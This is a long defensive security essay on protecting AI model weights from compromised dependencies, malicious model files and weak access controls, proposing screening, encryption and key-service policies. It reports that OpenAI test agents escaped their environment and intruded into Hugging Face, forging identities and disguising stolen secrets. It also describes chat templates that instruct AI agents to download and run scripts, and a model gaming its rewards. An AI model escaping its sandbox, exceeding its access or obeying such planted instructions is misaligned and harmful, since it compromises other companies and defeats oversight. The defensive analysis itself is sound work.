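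The agents had obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, so the lack of tampering seems to reflect, at least partly, what they were after rather than the defences. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline and noticed that the agents only asked the cloud provider to simulate their destructive requests. A criminal with the same access could have tried to plant code in Hugging Face's Python libraries, which many AI developers install. Other companies would then have received a compromised dependency.

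Detection was slow relative to the speed of the attack. Several security tools raised signals, but according to noze, nothing combined them into a serious alert during the attack. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents entered its production systems. It has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI was slower still. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

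A thief with access to the weights could copy out the example model's 2 TB in two and a half days over a steady connection of about 75 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections.

### The public record on stolen weights

There doesn't seem to be a widely reported case of someone stealing a model's weights through a compromised dependency. This is somewhat reassuring, but we can't infer much from it about how hard such a theft would be.

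One reason is where the malicious code ran. Programs that use LiteLLM are more likely to hold passwords for other companies' models than weights of their own. The TanStack packages ran on laptops, and the July intrusion entered through a data-processing worker. There is no evidence in any of the three cases of malicious code inside a training process, where an attacker who wanted weights would try to put it. There is also no good public test of whether that would work.

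What an attack reaches also depends on what the attackers want. Credentials are small, easy to sell and useful on almost any machine, so they suit malware that spreads to tens of thousands of computers. Model weights are enormous, and only a few machines at a few companies hold any worth stealing. A group that wanted them would have reason to choose its target carefully and keep quiet afterwards. A state that had copied a competitor's model would gain nothing by announcing it, and the victim would see nothing missing because it would still have its own copy.

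The July case gives mixed evidence on whether a theft could escape a careful investigation. The agents had disguised the data they sent out, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding. During its response, it also recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. This was an unusual advantage, and a more careful intruder would have left less behind.

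Copying 2 TB is much harder to hide than copying a list of passwords. Hugging Face ruled out bulk copying from its database by checking records of how much data had crossed the network, which can be measured without reading the contents. A developer that keeps such records for every route out of its cluster could be fairly confident that nobody had taken a whole model, even if it couldn't account for every stolen key. Without them, "no evidence of theft" may mean only that nobody could have detected one. In its statement on TanStack, OpenAI didn't specify which records its investigators examined.

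In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, which anyone may download, but didn't discuss whether private models had been copied. According to the later timeline, the agents accessed only five customer datasets, which implies that they didn't open customers' private models.

Credential theft can also be the first stage of an attack on weights. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM took five days to move from a security scanner to that library, which has millions of weekly installations, using the credentials they stole at each step to reach the next. Attackers could use a password stolen from a researcher's laptop to move through an AI company in the same way, and investigators might never trace a later theft of weights back to the compromised package.

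## Screening packages, build tools, datasets and model files before they run

Once a malicious library is running inside the training job, the weight store can't distinguish its requests from the job's own. The best chance to stop the library is before it gets into the container image. At that stage, a company can examine both the package and the person or program requesting it. It can also take its time, because delaying an update is usually much less disruptive than stopping a training run.

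The table lists the checks in the order in which a package would meet them.

| Step | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of direct and indirect dependencies | Nothing by itself, but it shows quickly whether a bad release is in use | Work to keep it current |
| Lock file with hashes | New releases that arrive unasked, and altered files under an old version number | Someone has to make every update deliberately |
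| Internal mirror | Packages that nobody approved | A server that is itself a target and needs urgent patches |
| Waiting period | Malicious releases that other people find quickly | Bug fixes arrive later |
| Provenance check | Impostors, and releases made outside a project's normal build | Many packages have no provenance record |
| Build without network access | Code fetched during installation, and theft of build secrets over the network | Packages that download parts of themselves stop working |
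| Review before the weight-handling image | Malicious changes that a careful reader can see | Skilled staff time |

### Inventory, lock files and the mirror

The inventory has to include indirect dependencies (packages that other packages bring in) and build tools. The LiteLLM attack, for example, began in a security scanner, which wouldn't appear in a list of the libraries a program imports.

A lock file fixes the exact version of every package and records a hash of each package file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The installer refuses any file with a different hash. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, a command that lists installed Python packages, is not a proper lock file because it records only names and versions. For build steps, PyPI recommends naming the hash of a specific source version instead of a version label, because someone can point a label at different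 code. Projects that had done this with Trivy's build step would have kept running the old code in March, when the attackers redirected nearly all of its labels.

Locking a version doesn't help if it is already malicious. A developer who updated LiteLLM during the attack would have recorded the malicious release with its correct hash, and later builds would have accepted it. An internal mirror can make this worse by still serving its copy after the public index has withdrawn the package, so its operators need to act on withdrawals as well as new releases.

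The mirror is still worth having because it gives the company one place to apply the remaining checks. But it is also a possible way out, as the July escape from OpenAI's test environment showed. JFrog has since fixed the flaws that OpenAI's models found in its mirror software, Artifactory. A safer design would use two servers, one that downloads packages from the internet and another that serves approved copies to the cluster and has no internet route of its own.

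### How long to wait for a new release

With a waiting period, the installer or mirror ignores releases younger than a set age, and PyPI gives three days as an example. When PyPI wrote its advice in spring 2026, the Python installer uv already supported such a setting and pip was about to add one.

A three-day wait would have been more than long enough for the noisier attacks of 2026. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases within four hours. The TanStack attackers began publishing at about 19:20 UTC on 11 May, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, went out less than five hours later.

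A three-day wait before installing new releases would not have stopped the xz backdoor of 2024. Xz is a compression tool whose library is part of most Linux systems. Version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, came out on 24 February. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days later, after investigating why remote logins on a test machine were about half a second slower than usual. A company with a three-day wait could have installed the release 31 days before his disclosure. A five-week wait would have kept it out by one day, and only because Freund happened to investigate the slow logins.

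An attack on model weights would probably look more like the xz attack than the LiteLLM one. The malicious code could check for a host with eight GPUs and a large model in memory and do nothing anywhere else, so the thousands of people who installed the package in its first few days would see nothing wrong. Waiting a few days to install new releases works well against malware that attacks everyone, but much less well against malware that targets a particular victim.

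If everyone waited, malware detection would probably slow somewhat but not stop. Users raised the alarm about LiteLLM, and some of them presumably had installed it. But PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan its packages and can find some malware without waiting for victims.

### Security patches can't always wait

Attackers can exploit a known flaw while a company waits to install the fix. For example, Hugging Face fixed several serious flaws in diffusers, its library for image-generating models, on 1 May 2026, and public vulnerability entries followed that month. A company that waits three days before installing new releases could have installed the fix on 4 May, but one that waits 35 days, long enough to have avoided the xz backdoor, would have been exposed until 5 June.

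Updating the mirror itself is more urgent. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists six version lines of Artifactory that needed updates as of 28 August. By 2 September, the US agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A company that waited 35 days from 28 August to update would have run a vulnerable mirror throughout September.

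PyPI therefore recommends pairing the waiting period with a vulnerability scanner. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, skip the wait for security updates by default.

This exception gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix. To reduce the risk, a company could require an advisory from someone other than the package's publisher and have a reviewer read the change before approving it. It could also set different waits for different machines. Software that faces the internet should get fixes within hours or days. The training image can often wait several weeks for an ordinary update, especially if the hosts can't receive connections from outside.

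### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record is a signed statement of which build process produced a package, and from which source. It can expose a lookalike package, because whoever registers one can't produce a valid record from the real project's repository. A missing record can also expose a release that someone uploads directly with a stolen password, but only if the project normally publishes records. LiteLLM adopted the publishing method that supports them only after the March attack, so the lack of a record for the malicious releases probably wouldn't have stood out.

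The malicious TanStack packages had valid records. SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of build security, explains how. An automated TanStack check ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's permissions. The attacker proposed a change whose code planted altered files in a cache of downloaded packages. When TanStack's release process later loaded those files, the malicious code read the process's short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

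According to OSV, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The provenance records correctly named the repository, build service and release process, but couldn't show that the attackers' code had been running inside the build. Short-lived tokens didn't help either, because the malicious code used one while it was still valid.

According to the SLSA project, the records that npm produces meet its Build Level 2, although several reports said the packages had met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache, influence a later build or reach the signing key. The project argues that a true Level 3 service would have blocked this attack. It is defending its own scheme, but the argument seems right, since the attack depended on a shared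 cache.

Even a Level 3 provenance record doesn't show that the source code is harmless. SLSA also notes that a check for the expected build service would have approved the TanStack packages. A better clue was that both release runs failed because TanStack's own tests found a problem, though by then the malicious code had already published the packages. An alert for any release from a failed run could have caught this within minutes, but standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded.

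A company can get stronger evidence by rebuilding a package from source on its own machines, which don't share the original project's cache. If the package builds identically every time, a mismatch with the public version is a strong warning. Rebuilding from the repository would have helped with xz as well. The backdoor's payload was in the public source repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive, so a build from the repository would have left the payload inactive.

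Rebuilding every package from source would be slow and sometimes impossible, because large GPU frameworks can take hours to compile and NVIDIA supplies some of its libraries only as binaries. It makes the most sense to start with the packages that will run alongside the model weights.

### Building offline and reviewing the result

The build can run in two stages. The first downloads every file listed in the lock file and checks the hashes. The second installs the files on a machine with no network connection.

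The TanStack attack shows why the second stage matters. According to OSV, each malicious package listed an extra optional dependency, which npm fetched from GitHub rather than from its own index. A script in this dependency started the malware and then deliberately failed, so npm discarded the dependency and left no trace of it among the installed packages. On a machine with no network access, npm couldn't have fetched the dependency, so nothing would have started the malware during installation, although the malware file would still have been in the TanStack package.

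An offline build also prevents installation code from sending stolen credentials directly to an attacker. But the resulting image can still contain malicious code that runs when the training job imports the package, so the image needs a review before it gets access to the weights.

Reviewers can focus on what changed since the last approved version. In the TanStack packages, they would have seen the strange new dependency and a 2.3 MB file of deliberately unreadable code. The xz backdoor would have been much harder to spot, because its payload looked like compressed test data and xz release archives normally contained build scripts that weren't in the repository.

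The time spent on review depends mostly on the number of packages. If the training image has 300 packages, a quarter of them release an update each month, and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 150 hours a month, or about one person's full-time work. Removing packages that the training job doesn't need is probably the best way to reduce this work. AI models can do some of the reading, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to mislead AI reviewers. Their draft SL5 standard would allow only tested and signed code inside a weight enclave.

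### Model files can contain programs

Outside models and datasets need similar checks, because files in some formats can run code when a program opens them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to any function. PyTorch's usual checkpoint format uses pickle, although by default, recent versions restrict what such a file can do.

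In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported a supposed language model that contained no weights. It was a 10.2 KB pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The file had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not finished, so a three-day wait and a clean scan would have offered little protection.

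A legitimate library can also open a dangerous file unsafely. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint run code with the same access as the program loading it. A company's own checkpoints can carry malicious code too, if a less trusted job can write a pickle checkpoint that the training job later loads.

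Safetensors is a safer format for weights because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't append a hidden program. Loaders for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, ignore anything after the last tensor.

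A model download usually includes files besides the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes models whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, the loader ran that code before reading any weights.

Custom code could sometimes run even when the user had left this option off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in the diffusers library that Hugging Face fixed in May. The library checked for custom code in one place and loaded it in another. In one case, when the user hadn't asked for any custom code, the loader looked in the repository for a file called `None.py` and ran it if it existed. In another, an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the library's two requests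 to the server.

A company can avoid these problems by importing only the safetensors file and settings that someone has reviewed, then loading them with model code from its own image. It should also record the files' hashes, since a repository can change after approval.

Popularity is a poor substitute for screening. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and included a malicious loading script. The repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

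### Chat templates and datasets

A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. Safetensors and GGUF models can both come with one. Many programs run templates in a restricted environment, so a malicious template usually can't take over the machine directly, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. Pillar Security and researchers at Fujitsu studied this kind of tampering across 18 models and four inference engines.

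Düzgün searched all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In three, a trigger phrase made the model's template produce an instruction for any AI agent using the model to download and run a script. In the other two, the template made the model begin its answers with a command that unpacked malware hidden at the end of the model file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that these two models had clean templates when they appeared on 22 November, and that the attacker changed the templates four days later. A waiting period should therefore start again whenever a file changes.

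Five models out of millions is a very low rate, though a scan can miss new kinds of attack. The risk to weights is greatest when researchers test an outside model as an agent, because its commands run with whatever access they give it. Researchers can avoid the template problem by supplying their own reviewed template.

The malicious dataset in the Hugging Face intrusion shows that a file can do damage before it runs any code. According to Elastic, a security software company, the dataset first exposed the worker's files through a feature of HDF5, a scientific data format, that lets one file refer to data stored in another. A template in the dataset's configuration then ran the agents' code. So a safe format must not be able to run code or refer to anything outside the file.

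If a dataset or model comes only in a risky format, a company can convert it on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access. Only the converted file should leave the machine, in a simple format that the receiving program checks before using it. Malicious code might take over the machine, but there would be little on it to steal.

### Staging isolation for outside data

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard requires this kind of separation at SL5. All outside data first goes into a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools then scan it for attempts to poison a model's training, override its instructions or trick it with specially designed inputs. Data that fails the screening stays in quarantine.

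The draft describes reliable detection of adversarial content as "an open research problem" and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. It calls for companies to fund research into better ones.

Under the draft's detailed requirements, people review only the data that automated tools flag or can't process, and companies may review just a sample of that data. The overview, however, says that data stays in staging until it has completed both automated detection and human review. Limiting human review is understandable because training datasets can contain trillions of words, but it means that an attack the tools miss can get through without anyone looking at it.

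The company doesn't have to rely entirely on detection to stop malicious code. Converting a pickle file to safetensors, for example, removes its instructions whether or not a scanner recognises them as malicious. No similar conversion exists for text that manipulates a model, because the company wants to keep the text itself. This is a serious problem wherever AI agents read outside data and can also run commands or approve code, since a successful attack on an agent could bring malicious code back in through the company's own build system.

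## Deciding which people and programs may read the weights

Screening will miss some malicious packages. A package's code gets the access of whatever program imports it, so the harm a missed package can do depends largely on how many programs can read the weights. A company can keep that number small by putting an enforcement point with a narrow policy in front of the weight store. This won't stop a malicious library inside the approved training job, but it can make that job and a few others the only useful places for an attacker to insert code.

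### Finding and encrypting every copy

A policy on the weight store protects only the copies kept there. The example run writes about 580 checkpoints to the store, but other copies build up elsewhere. GPU hosts may cache the latest checkpoint on local disks to restart faster. An evaluation team may keep its own copy, and the inference team may have made a compressed one. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the example model from 2 TB to 0.5 TB, so the compressed copy is the easiest to steal. Even crash reports can contain weights if they include the memory of a failed process.

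Some copies of the weights may be on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. So the inventory has to cover rented storage and GPU hosts. The company also needs to prevent new copies from being made in unexpected places. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it uses its cloud providers' policy tools to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

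The next step is for the GPU hosts to encrypt each checkpoint before sending it to the store, and for a separate key service to hold the keys. A forgotten copy is then useless without its key. Many storage systems already encrypt their disks automatically, but they decrypt a file for any program with permission to read it, so disk encryption mainly helps if someone steals a disk.

Encrypting checkpoints also makes the enforcement point much easier to run. Rose and colleagues say that resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point, but a gateway that had to pass 12 TB at every restart could slow the whole job. If the checkpoints are encrypted, the gateway can stand in front of the key service instead and pass only 32-byte keys. Even if all 2,000 hosts requested a key at each of nine daily restarts, the service would handle only 18,000 requests a day. If 16 hosts split a checkpoint,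 each decrypts 750 GB, which takes under a minute with eight processor cores at 2 GB/s each.

Each checkpoint should have its own encryption key, so that a stolen key decrypts only that checkpoint. The store should still restrict who can download the encrypted files, because a thief who already has one needs only its 32-byte key, which is far easier to smuggle out than 2 TB of weights.

### Giving each job its own identity

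The key service must identify the program making each request. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each program a signed, short-lived identity document. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation, an agent on the host looks up the program's container and the image it came from. If these match a registered entry, the agent gives the program its identity document. The program doesn't need a stored password to get this document, so malicious code can't steal one from a configuration file.

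Cloud providers offer similar identities, but each job needs its own. If the provider attaches an identity to a whole machine, every container on that machine may be able to use it, so a data-processing worker that shares the machine with a training job could request keys as if it were the training job.

### A policy for the example run

The key service releases a checkpoint's key to the training job only if every condition in this table holds.

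| Condition | Required value | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job | The example run's training identity | Identity service |
| Code version | A container image on the run's approved list | The host's agent, with the build system's signature on the image |
| Host | One of the run's 2,000 GPU hosts | The host's own identity |
| Model | A checkpoint from this run, less than 24 hours old | The weight store's catalogue |
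| Purpose | Resuming training, with a restart recorded in the past hour | Job scheduler |
| Action | Reading only; no exports or changes to permissions | The request |

A separate rule lets the job create keys for new checkpoints. The service refuses every other request and alerts the security team, unless a second person has approved an exception.

The scheduler has to supply the purpose because malicious code could supply a false one. The scheduler can't verify intent, but it can confirm that an authorized person approved the job and that the job restarted. A library that requested a checkpoint in the middle of normal training would therefore be refused, although it could still wait for the next restart or copy the weights from memory.

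The code version must cover everything the process loads. If the job downloads a package when it starts or imports a script from a shared drive, the image can match the approved list while the process runs code that nobody has reviewed. The company has to block both the downloads and the imports.

Rose and colleagues describe two ways to combine access conditions. A criteria-based system requires all of them, while a score-based system adds up weighted evidence and grants access above a threshold. They see advantages in scores that include recent behaviour, because these adapt faster than fixed rules. Scoring is seriously risky for weights, though, because a familiar host and a normal time of day could make up for an unapproved image. It seems safer to require every condition and use behaviour only to raise alerts or add further checks.

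Strict rules will sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rolling back three days of a training run in February after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In the example run, a rollback that long would span about 32 checkpoints and go well past the 24-hour limit, so a second person would have to approve it. Rose and colleagues also expect a new policy to wrongly refuse some requests while administrators tune it. The company can find many of these errors by first running the policy on a small test job, where a mistake won't leave 16,000 GPUs idle.

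### Three requests for the same checkpoint

Suppose a GPU fails and the training job restarts. Each host requests the key to the latest checkpoint. The key service releases it because the identity, image and host match, the checkpoint is two hours old, and the scheduler has recorded the restart. The hosts then decrypt their parts of the checkpoint. If an approved library in the image is malicious, it also gets the key. But someone who altered the image after approval would not get the key, because the image would no longer match the list of approved images.

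The second request comes from a data-processing worker whose deduplication library is malicious. The worker has a valid identity, but for a different job, so the key service refuses the request and raises an alert. Even if the malicious code has also stolen an identity document from the training job, the request fails because the worker isn't one of the run's 2,000 hosts and runs a different image. The code would have to take over a GPU host to get further, so the worker's Kubernetes permissions matter as much as the policy on the keys.

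The third request is harder to judge because the researcher may have a good reason to open the checkpoint in a notebook, an interactive program that runs code as it is typed. The key service denies the request, even though the researcher is trusted and the project is approved, because a notebook has no fixed code version to check. Every new line changes the program, and a single import can bring in an unreviewed package.

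Thiergart and colleagues take the same position in their draft SL5 standard, which bans interactive coding environments inside weight enclaves. The researcher can still use the notebook to send prompts to the model. If the experiment needs the weights themselves, the researcher can submit it as a job with a fixed image and have someone review the code. Submitting jobs is slower, especially for exploratory work where researchers use each result to decide what code to write next, and they will look for ways around the ban if the alternatives are poor.

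### When a second person has to approve

Most reads by programs can't wait for a person to approve them. If a training run were interrupted as often as Meta's 54-day run, someone would have to approve a restart about every three hours, day and night. It makes more sense for people to approve the run's policy once and for software to check each restart against it. Human approval is better suited to rare requests that could take weights beyond the policy's control, such as exporting a copy, giving a person direct access or changing the policy itself.

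Anthropic's *Frontier model security* (2023) describes an arrangement in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must give a coworker a business reason and ask for time-limited permission. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports how Anthropic applies this to model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

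If ordinary software enforces the two approvals, anyone who controls that software can skip them. As one alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that divide a secret between people. In a simple version, the key service generates a random number *a* as long as the key *k*. It gives *a* to one person and *b = k XOR a* to the other, where XOR is a bit-by-bit operation that undoes itself when repeated. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but *a XOR b* gives *k*. The service must then delete its copy of the key. The machine that later combines the two numbers will hold the whole key, so it needs strong protection.

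Thiergart and colleagues also require at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. This mainly defends against dishonest employees, who would have to recruit a colleague. It is less effective against a compromised dependency, because the same malicious package may already be on both approvers' laptops and could change the destination of a genuine export request before either person approves it. To prevent this, approvers need a separate device with very little software on it, which shows the model, size and destination of the export.

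### Replacing raw reads with narrower services

A company has to write fewer such policies when fewer jobs need the weights. In 2024, RAND proposed protecting weights with copy-resistant interfaces. Anthropic said the same year that it would give researchers tools that don't need direct access to weights, and those plans are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows the benefit of separating permission to query a model from permission to read its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. They could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, for roughly two weeks, but nobody took its weights. A key that only permits queries gives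 its holder no direct way to download a checkpoint. However, the contractors may never have wanted the weights, so the incident didn't test this separation against a determined thief.

Different kinds of research need different services.

| Research task | What a service can provide | What still needs the raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's behaviour | Answers to prompts | The inference server |
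| Fine-tuning on new data | Training on the researcher's data and settings, with the new weights kept in the store | The fine-tuning service |
| Studying activations (the intermediate results inside a model) | Values from chosen layers, up to a quota | The service that runs the model |
| Studying or editing individual parameters | Results from a reviewed analysis job | The analysis job |
| Writing new training or inference code | A smaller, less sensitive model to develop on | Final tests on the full model |

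The last two tasks are the hardest to do through an interface. A researcher who wants to find structure in the parameters may not know in advance which calculations to run, and results from a smaller model don't always carry over to a larger one. Thiergart and colleagues allow lower-risk models outside the enclave, which helps researchers develop a method but not run the final experiment.

Activations need a quota because they can reveal weights. Many parts of a model multiply an input *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce an output *y = Wx*. If *x* contains *n* numbers, *n* suitable pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to calculate all of *W*. But a thief has to collect at least as many output numbers as there are weights in the table, so limiting the volume of output also limits the theft. At 1 GB a day, collecting 2 TB would take about five and a half years. Malicious code that could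 use the accounts of 100 researchers with that quota would take 20 days, so the company also needs a limit on the total across all accounts.

Ordinary text answers reveal much less about the exact weights, but they can help someone train an imitation, so a company still has to watch how people use the interface. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic defines a successful imitation attack as one that involves at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in the imitating model's abilities.

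Each service also runs third-party libraries, and a malicious library in the inference server could read the weights there. But the company can carefully review a few fixed programs, which it can't do for every researcher's notebook.

### What the labs say they do

Anthropic's February report lists ten main controls for weight security. About half concern employees and their devices, including two-person approval, physical security keys and a rule that only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights. Employee devices are also limited to pre-approved software, but this may not stop a malicious Python library, because such controls often approve the Python program as a whole and not each module it imports.

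Another control rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. This should make a stolen token useless on an attacker's own computer. The control would help less if the attacker could enrol outside machines in the company's private network, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

None of the ten controls ties a running job's access to its code version. The 2025 report describes signature checks in the build system, so Anthropic may have a similar control that it hasn't described. The August list has the same ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. There are good reasons to hide weak points from attackers, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how complete the controls are.

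Anthropic says these protections are meant to stop most non-state attackers. It excludes states that specifically target the company and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. A malicious library in a training job has much the same access as one of those insiders. A criminal group that Anthropic aims to stop could therefore use such a library to gain a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't claim to defend against.

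Changes that Anthropic announced in August deal with programs more directly. The company said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and that internal services now had to verify each other's identity before communicating. It didn't say how many accounts still had that access.

Anthropic is also moving towards isolated systems for weights. In May 2026, it said in its safety roadmap that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolation "in the near future". It aims to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027.

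The draft SL5 standard suggests where other labs might be heading. It builds on RAND's levels and turns the general advice of 2024 into specific rules on signed code, notebooks and dual approval. The group behind it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed doesn't imply endorsement, and it also doesn't show that either company follows the draft.

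### When the decision point fails

All of these rules depend on the decision point, which includes the key service. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can change its rules might make an unapproved change or a mistake. An attacker who took over the component that sets up connections could also grant access that policy would refuse. Rose and colleagues recommend configuring and monitoring these components carefully and logging every change for auditors to examine.

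Someone may read a log too late to protect model weights. One host in the example could receive the full 2 TB over its GPU links in five seconds. Policy changes therefore need a second person's approval before they take effect. The decision point should reject any change without two valid signatures, even if its own administrators submit it.

Mistakes can be harder to notice than attacks. From May 2025 until April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. An access policy could fail in the same way as these content filters, and reviewers could mistake the lack of log entries for a lack of violations.

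Regularly sending requests that should fail would catch many such mistakes. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait for intruders, and a company could use similar files in these tests. Every hour, a dummy data-processing worker would request the key to a fake checkpoint. If the service released the key, or refused without recording the attempt, a separate system would alert the security team.

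A stolen signing key is more dangerous because it lets an attacker create new identities, as the agents did at Hugging Face. A company can keep its signing key in a hardware module that signs documents without revealing the key. An attacker who controls the identity service could still get signatures from the module, but only until the company regained control. The key service can also check each identity against the identity service's issuance records. A document forged elsewhere with a copied key would have no matching entry.

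The policy table lists a source for each piece of evidence so that a thief can't forge all of it with one stolen key. That would be possible if one service signed a document stating the job, image, host and purpose, so the identity service, build system, host and scheduler each sign separately. Hardware attestation can strengthen the host's evidence by having a chip sign a statement of the software the host has loaded.

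The decision point contains outside software too, so it could include a compromised dependency. Rose and colleagues recommend putting it on a network that is logically separate from ordinary traffic. This makes the decision point harder to reach but doesn't remove malicious code already inside. The best protection is probably to keep the decision point small. A key service needs some cryptographic, networking and policy software, but far fewer packages than a training image, so a company can realistically have someone read every update before installing it.

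## Renewing and revoking access during jobs that run for weeks

A training job may pass every check when it starts and turn out a day later to contain a malicious library. By then the weights are in GPU memory. As Rose and colleagues describe, the decision point can order an open connection closed, but closing it doesn't delete the data that has already passed through. If the company only refuses the job's next request, the malicious code can keep reading the weights for as long as the job runs.

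### Sessions made for people

Most session rules are designed for a person at a keyboard. NIST's *Session Management* requires periodic reauthentication to confirm that the user is still there. At the middle of its three assurance levels, it recommends limiting sessions to 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity.

These limits don't suit the example run, which lasts 54 days with nobody there to log in again each day. The job writes a checkpoint only every 2 hours and 13 minutes, so a one-hour inactivity limit would end its session with the weight store before every save. To avoid these interruptions, an operator might give the job a password that never expires, which would be worse.

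NIST prefers sessions to constant credential checks because the checks annoy people, who then look for workarounds. Programs don't have this problem, so a company can make them renew their credentials very often.

### What hourly credentials cost and what they protect

SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a deployment guide for SPIRE, uses one-hour identity certificates for programs. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the agent normally renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime, which here means every 30 minutes. At that rate, each host in the example would renew 2,592 times over 54 days. The 2,000 hosts together would renew about 5.2 million times, or only about 1.1 times a second.

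Reliability is a bigger concern than load. If one renewal in a million failed and every failure stopped the job, the run would stop about five times. Renewing early mostly prevents this, because the agent still has 30 minutes to retry after a failure and by default waits at most about four minutes between attempts. Retrying doesn't fix a wrong clock, though. SPIFFE warns that a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that all its peers reject.

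Short-lived credentials protect against an attacker who copies one and uses it elsewhere later. If a one-hour certificate is renewed at the halfway point, a stolen copy works for another 30 to 60 minutes. A credential issued for a whole 54-day run and stolen halfway through would work for another 27 days.

One-hour certificates don't protect against malicious code that is still running, because a malicious library inside the training process gets each new certificate along with the rest of the job. Five-minute certificates would require 12 times as many renewals and wouldn't fix this.

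An hour can also be long enough for a theft. If a copied credential worked from another machine in the cluster, a thief could transfer the full 2 TB over one GPU's link in 40 seconds.

### Tying a credential to its host

Binding an access token to a certificate can make some copied credentials useless immediately. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, an internet standard, ties a token to a certificate, so the server accepts the token only from a client that can prove it has the matching private key. This stops an attacker who finds a token in a log file. It may not stop malicious code in the job, because SPIRE normally delivers the private key to the program, where the code can copy both the key and the token.

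To prevent this, the company can keep the private key outside the process. A separate program on the host can hold the key and open connections for the job, or a security chip can hold it and sign requests without revealing the key. The malicious code can still request a connection or a signature, but only while it is running on that host. The company can monitor that host and switch it off, which it can't do with an attacker's own computer.

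### Separate rights to write and read checkpoints

A training job writes checkpoints regularly but needs to read one only when it restarts. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), very large jobs commonly save every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or about every 33 minutes. The job's permanent permission should therefore cover only writing, and the key service should allow reading only at a restart.

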